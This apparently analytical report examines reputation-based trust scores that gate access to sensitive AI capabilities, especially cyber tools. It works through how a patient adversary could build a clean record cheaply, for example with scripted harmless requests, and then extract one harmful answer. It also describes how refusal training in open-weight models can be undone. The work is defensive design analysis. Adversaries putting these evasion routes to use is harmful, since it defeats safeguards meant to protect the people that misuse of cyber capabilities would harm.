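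Good conduct should probably fade with both use and time, and offences with time alone. Buchegger and Le Boudec fade their counts of good and bad conduct with each new observation, and also at regular intervals when nothing happens, so that people with bad records can redeem themselves even if nobody will deal with them. Under their rule, a long silence leaves a person's rating unchanged but makes it easier for new observations to change it. In the score used here, the same fading would pull everyone back towards one half, which seems reasonable when the provider has learned nothing new about them. But it would also let an offender wait out much of a bad record, and Robert Hanssen's eight-year break from spying suggests that some would.

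Separate rates make this harder for offenders, but they can also lower an honest user's score while the user is away. Suppose good conduct has a half-life of 30 days and flags have one of 300 days. A user with a good count of 50 and one mistaken flag has a score of 0.82. After two months of parental leave, the score is 0.58 and the user has lost access, because the good conduct has faded much more than the flag.

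A provider can avoid some of this by tying decay to events that make the old record less relevant:

- **A new device** raises the possibility that somebody else is using the account. The provider could suspend the benefits of the old score until the owner confirms their identity, and then restore it in full. A gradual decay would leave a thief with most of the trust on the first day, when it matters most.
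- **A new job** makes a credential out of date, though the person is the same. The record may still show how carefully they work, but not whether they still need access to sensitive material. It makes more sense to check the new employer than to lower the score.
- **A long silence** could lead to a fresh check when the user returns. Someone back from leave could pass it in minutes and would not need to send hundreds of messages to rebuild the score.

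Mundinger and Le Boudec explain that their system does not simply reset a score when behaviour changes, because there is no way to know in advance that it will. Events such as the use of a new device give an AI provider a hint of some changes. These hints help most against stolen, sold and neglected accounts, and least against someone who built up the account's record themselves.

None of these rules should apply to the record of what a user has already obtained, because the user still has that material no matter how much time has passed.

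### An adversary who stays active

Decay by use or time reduces the weight of old conduct, so an adversary can defeat it by producing new good conduct. With λ = 0.98 per message, a new user must send 104 harmless messages before the score can stay at or above the 0.8 threshold after a flagged one, compared with 43 without decay. An ordinary user might take a few days to send the extra 61 messages, but an automated account might take a few minutes. After that, the adversary can keep the score near its maximum just by continuing to use the system.

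A provider might respond by choosing a smaller λ. If A is the most that good conduct can count for, 1/(1 − λ), the first flagged message takes a user with a full record to a score of

A / (A + 11)

This is at least 0.8 only if A is at least 44, which requires a λ of about 0.977 or more. With a smaller λ, the first flagged message always ends access, so the adversary gets no harmful answer from a request that the classifier recognises. But an honest researcher who relies on past conduct gets no answer to a sensitive question either. The guardrail then treats both like strangers and no longer adapts usefully to good conduct.

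Changing the threshold or the penalty would change the figure of 44, but the choice would remain the same. Any decay rule calculates a score from the user's record, and a careful adversary's record can be identical to an honest user's until the first harmful request. If the rule allows the honest user's first sensitive request, it also allows the adversary's. Reducing the penalty for past offences slowly can make it very hard to get many harmful answers, because the adversary has to keep risking flags. But an adversary who needs only one answer can stop after getting it, so losing the provider's trust afterwards doesn't matter to them. To reduce the harm from that one answer, the provider has to limit what even its most trusted users can get.

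## Limits on what a trusted account can obtain

Limiting what a trusted account can obtain reduces the damage it can do. It also makes a good record less valuable, so fewer adversaries have a reason to build one.

### When waiting pays

If a failed attempt leaves an adversary with nothing, building a record pays when

p × V − C > U

Here p is the chance that the adversary gets harmful help through the trusted account before losing it, and V is what that help is worth to them. C is the extra cost of building the record. U is the value of what they could get without a record, for example from a new account or from a model they run on their own computer.

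Building a trusted record costs an adversary little. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), a government licence normally costs $15 per user per month, or $180 a year. Spending ten minutes on harmless requests on each of 250 working days would take about 42 hours, which costs $1,250 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour. If a script sends the requests instead and takes five hours to write, the labour costs $150. An adversary who uses the system for real work would have paid for it anyway, so the record costs nothing extra.

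The last column of this table assumes that p is 0.5 and U is $5,000.

| How the adversary builds a one-year record | Extra cost | Waiting pays if trusted access is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Pointless requests typed by hand | $1,430 | $12,860 |
| Pointless requests sent by a script | $330 | $10,660 |
| Real work | $0 | $10,000 |

Even the most expensive method raises the bar by less than 30%. Halving p would raise it by about 100%.

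But many adversaries who failed with the trusted account could still fall back on a new account or another model. Waiting then pays whenever

V > U + C/p

This lowers the three thresholds in the table to $7,860, $5,660 and $5,000. If the adversary's record cost nothing, p does not affect the decision, because they lose nothing by trying. Catching misuse sooner would still prevent harm, but it would not discourage this adversary from waiting.

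Making a trusted record slower to build does little against an adversary, whether or not they have a fallback, because they can build it by automating requests or doing real work. Limiting what a trusted account can obtain works in both cases because it makes the account less valuable to the adversary.

### Why newcomers pay for other people's cheating

If new identities are free, a person with a bad record can drop theirs and start again. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that this also disadvantages honest newcomers.

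In their model, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2, and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, both get nothing. Everyone can see the record attached to each name.

When names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, so cheats lose more than they gain. But a player who can change names freely can cheat and come back in the next round as a newcomer. Players can prevent this if established players cheat newcomers some of the time and newcomers accept it until they have a record of their own. A player then loses more by starting again than they gain from cheating once.

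Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better than dues in a large population where a few people are malicious or make mistakes. If a tenth of the players are replaced by new ones in each round, the dues reduce the total payoff by about 5% compared with full cooperation.

A probation period for new accounts works less well against a patient adversary, who wants to keep a good reputation. It hardly hurts the adversary, who still gets useful ordinary help throughout, but an honest researcher who needs sensitive help goes without it for months.

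An entry fee has a similar fault. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee can shut out poor people and still be too small to deter rich ones. A $1,000 deposit would stop many students from using an AI system, but not a group funded by a government.

In one proposed system, an intermediary certifies one name per person in each community. The intermediary checks who the person is, but encryption prevents it from learning which name they use. On an AI system, this would stop one person from building many clean histories and make it hard for a banned user to return. It would not stop someone who patiently built trust under one name and needed to misuse it only once.

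### Bust-out fraud

Lenders have lost money to patient adversaries through bust-out fraud, in which a borrower uses credit normally and repays it, gets higher limits and more cards, then spends everything available and disappears. *How to Prevent Bust-Out Fraud and Synthetic Identity Risk*, from the credit bureau TransUnion, says that fraudsters with invented identities often spend up to two years building a credit record. TransUnion put the losses on bank cards at $1 billion a year.

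*Bust-Out Fraud* (Figueroa, 2025) also cites TransUnion figures showing that 0.02% of customers behave this way and that each case costs $27,000 on average. The Federal Reserve cites an average loss of $90,000 for bust-outs with invented identities, while PaymentsJournal gives an average unpaid balance of $15,000 for such identities in 2016. Lenders often record these frauds as ordinary bad debts, so nobody knows the true total.

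Some fraudsters avoid the wait. In one conspiracy, 22 defendants helped invent more than 7,000 people and gave them false credit histories, according to the Justice Department. Confirmed losses exceeded $200 million, or about $29,000 per invented person. Digital Transactions' *Misclassifed Bust-Out Schemes* describes other fraudsters who recruit real people with good credit to apply for many cards. Recruiting them resembles buying a trusted AI account with the owner's help.

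The Federal Reserve says that an account may show no suspicious activity before a bust-out. Afterward, the fraudster looks much like an honest borrower who has taken on too much debt, and TransUnion lists such borrowers among the people a lender may confuse with fraudsters.

Much of the advice to lenders is about screening applications. TransUnion, which sells fraud detection tools, recommends checking applicants' details against Social Security records and examining the history of their devices. It also recommends using models to identify people who stop paying after a period of good behaviour, but gives no figure for how much fraud any of this prevents. The Federal Reserve advises lenders to review all their credit losses for invented identities and search for related accounts. An AI provider could do the same after each confirmed case of misuse.

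Lenders have a large advantage over AI providers because a credit limit roughly caps their losses on each account. If TransUnion's two averages describe the same customers, bust-outs cost about $5.40 per customer, which a lender can recover through fees and interest. An AI provider can't make up for harm to a hospital or a stranger this way, so it has more reason than a lender to keep its limits low.

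### What each control stops

The table compares six controls against the four ways a trusted account comes to do harm. A hardware passkey is a login credential stored on a physical device.

| Control | User planned misuse from the start | Honest user turned | Account bought or stolen | Credential was false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure cap | Limits the amount | Limits the amount | Limits the amount | Limits the amount |
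| Access only for a declared project | Helps if somebody else confirms the project | Helps if somebody else confirms the project | Helps if the new user is outside the project's network | Helps if the check exposes the lie |
| Fresh check before a high-risk request | Little help | Helps if the job or permission has ended | Strong, if it checks the person | May expose the lie |
| Approval by a second person | Strong, unless they collude | Strong, unless they collude | Strong | Weak if the whole organisation is fake |
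| Hardware passkey | No help | No help | Strong against theft, weak against sale | No help |
| Fast revocation | Only after detection | Only after detection | Only after detection | Only after detection |

An **exposure cap** limits what any account can obtain before the provider checks it again, however good its record. In the earlier trust score example without decay, a user with 500 safe messages could get twelve harmful answers. With a cap of three sensitive answers, that user would get only three before the next check.

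But a cap of three would be a nuisance to an honest researcher who needs 40 sensitive answers a week. If each check took ten minutes, the researcher would spend more than two hours a week on them. A cap of 20 would reduce this to about 20 minutes, but would let an adversary get 20 answers before a check. A provider could ease this tradeoff by counting how many components of a harm a user has obtained, as an inventory does, instead of counting answers.

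The cap also has to apply per person rather than per account, because somebody with 100 accounts and a cap of three answers on each could get 300. If the allowance renews each month without a real check, a patient user can collect twelve times the cap in a year.

Delays in processing can let an account exceed its cap, as lenders have found. FICO's *Key Considerations to Manage Bust-Out Fraud and Check Kiting* describes fraudsters who pay off a card with bad cheques and spend the restored credit before the cheques bounce. The balance can reach double the original limit. An AI provider could have the same problem if several agents on one account started sensitive tasks before the system had counted the first. The provider should deduct each task from the account's allowance before the work begins.

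**Declared projects.** OpenAI already ties some access to a project. Under its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, even after approval, an owner at the customer's organisation still has to switch on the reduced safeguards for approved users or for a particular internal project. By default, programs can reach GPT‑6 Cyber only from network addresses the customer has listed in advance.

These settings control who can send a request and from where. They would stop someone outside the network from using a stolen password, but would do less against an employee inside the project who asked for help with a different target.

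OpenAI has also trained GPT‑6 Cyber to respect instructions about which systems it may touch, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026). This protects an honest tester if the model would otherwise go beyond the systems they meant to test, but a dishonest tester can list systems they have no permission to attack. The limit would be stronger if the client who owns the systems told the provider what the tester may attack and until when.

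According to CyberScoop, OpenAI officials told reporters that GPT‑6 Cyber would check in with the company more often when a user asks for high-risk work. The value of such a check depends on the evidence it requires. A tap on a security key shows that somebody has the key. A live selfie can reveal that an account has changed hands, and a call to the client can reveal that a contract ended last month. A professional who has a valid contract but intends harm would pass all three checks.

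Organisations using Daybreak must name one person to run the first workflow and another to review it. In its guide, OpenAI asks them to keep humans involved in high-impact findings, but this does not require a colleague to approve each dangerous request beforehand.

Real approval could reduce an adversary's payoff. Suppose that one colleague in 20 would collude and that the others would catch a harmful request 80% of the time. A harmful request would then get through 24% of the time (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2). If p was 0.5 without approval, it would fall to 0.12. In the example above, an adversary with a free record and no fallback would wait only if trusted access was worth more than about $41,700, instead of $10,000. With a fallback, the threshold would stay at $5,000, but the adversary would succeed about a quarter as often.

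These rates are invented. Approvers may become careless after hundreds of harmless requests. Accomplices helped many of the insiders in the banking study, so the person who makes a request should not choose who approves it.

Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber to use a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Existing members had until 1 October to comply, OpenAI says. Those who don't can still use ChatGPT, but with the standard safeguards.

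The device holds a secret that never leaves it, so a fake login page can't capture the secret as it could a password. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), the company also turns off passwords and recovery by email or text message, so a thief who has taken over someone's email can't use it to reset the login. It also shortens sessions and alerts the owner to new logins.

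Someone who sells an account can also hand over the device that stores its passkey. To make sales harder, the provider would have to combine the passkey with occasional checks of who is using it.

**Fast revocation.** OpenAI tells customers to allow about 10 minutes for a change to workspace access to take effect, and up to about 15 minutes for an API project. GPT‑6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours to break into the AI Security Institute's test network. If the provider detected such an attack in its first hour, it could probably revoke access before the attack succeeded.

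Detecting misuse usually takes much longer than revoking access. A provider that needs a week to notice misuse gains almost nothing by reducing revocation time from 15 minutes to one.

### Where one answer is enough

If a single answer could help somebody kill many people, an exposure cap fails even when it works as intended, because the lowest useful cap still allows the adversary one answer.

In such areas, a clean history should not give an account any additional access. Trusted access would then be worth no more than an untrusted account, so V would equal U. Since p can't exceed 1 and C can't be negative, p × V − C could never exceed U. V also could not exceed U + C/p, so the adversary would gain nothing by waiting, even with a fallback.

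Some experts still need dangerous information for their work. The provider can give it to them on grounds other than account trust, such as an institution that takes responsibility and a human expert who approves the particular request. It can also refuse everyone and leave experts to get the material through the laboratories and government programmes that already control it. Both options are slow, but delay is more acceptable here than elsewhere because few people need this kind of help.

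OpenAI already denies many trusted users reduced safeguards on its strongest models. Members of Daybreak Blue get the standard safeguards on Astra and GPT‑6.2 Astra, however long they have been in the programme. Even members of Daybreak Red need separate approval for GPT‑6 Cyber. OpenAI set these limits because of the danger the models pose, but they also mean that a good record at one level does not automatically give a user access to the next.

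### Who pays for the limits

Every limit also delays honest people. If one applicant in 10,000 is an adversary, a six-month probation makes honest applicants wait a combined total of about 5,000 years for each adversary it delays.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate defensive work. According to Fortune (2026), only a handful of partners had full access to the model's cyber abilities at first, and OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI also warned that its safety checks might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

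Small organisations have fewer ways to qualify. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, although OpenAI says some may have access as an exception. A freelance penetration tester may therefore be unable to get tools that a larger competitor uses every day. Someone who works alone also can't get a second person's approval unless a client or professional body provides the approver.

Money is a smaller obstacle. A pair of security keys costs $68, according to Clauday's *OpenAI Hands Out Hardware Keys. The Trusted Access Tier Just Got Operational*. OpenAI has also offered defenders $1 billion in credits, as Fadilpašić reported in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (2026). Credits help a small hospital pay for access, but they don't help a tester whom the rules exclude.

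The strict login rules also create a risk for honest users. OpenAI's support staff can't restore an account with Advanced Account Security if its owner loses every key and recovery code, so a researcher could lose years of work.

Individual applicants have to pass a government ID check, so people without accepted documents may never reach these later checks. A refugee with no current passport could fail despite being an excellent security researcher. Nationality can also limit access. In June 2026, Anthropic took two models offline to comply with a US directive against their use by foreign nationals, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). A provider could accept a reference from a known employer or university in place of some documents, but it would then depend on how carefully that institution checks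 people.

Honest users also give up some privacy. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members with personal accounts that it would use their session data to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some feared they would be helping train a competitor to their own businesses. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, later told CyberScoop that members could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse.

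### Open-weight models

An adversary may not need an account. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download such a model and run it without a provider monitoring its use. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity was six to seven months behind closed models in October 2026.

Other measurements are similar. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months in the summer of 2026, compared with six to ten months in 2025. The leading open model at the time, GLM‑5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Even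 when a developer trains a model to refuse, someone who has the parameters can often undo the training.

Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long test attack cost $46 with GLM‑5.2 and $85 with the older Claude models that performed about as well. Epoch AI found that the newer GLM‑5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users. For an adversary who needs only this kind of help, U is already high and a trusted account adds little.

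Suppose a closed model learns a new attack skill today and an open model matches it in six and a half months. A three-month probation delays a patient adversary by three months, but a twelve-month probation delays them by only six and a half months, because they can then download the open model. For the remaining five and a half months, the probation holds back only people who obey the rules.

The delay also uses up the advantage that restricted access should give defenders. AISI describes a window in which defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A defender who spends six months earning trust misses nearly all of that window. A provider that wants defenders to benefit from it has to decide on access within days or weeks, so it must rely more on credentials, client permission and exposure caps than on a long history of use.

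Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes further, arguing that open models have made the dispute over restricting Anthropic's Mythos irrelevant. That seems too strong, because the closed models keep improving. An adversary who finishes a year's probation gets the newest model open to trusted users, which may still be months ahead of anything they could download. Such a lead matters most against well-defended targets. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM‑5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

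The lead may be smaller for some tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM‑5.3 beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol at finding known software flaws in one benchmark. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM‑5.3.

All of these gaps concern cybersecurity, and AISI warns against using its results to draw conclusions about other abilities. A provider that shortens its probation for penetration testers because open models are close behind would need separate evidence before doing the same for biologists.
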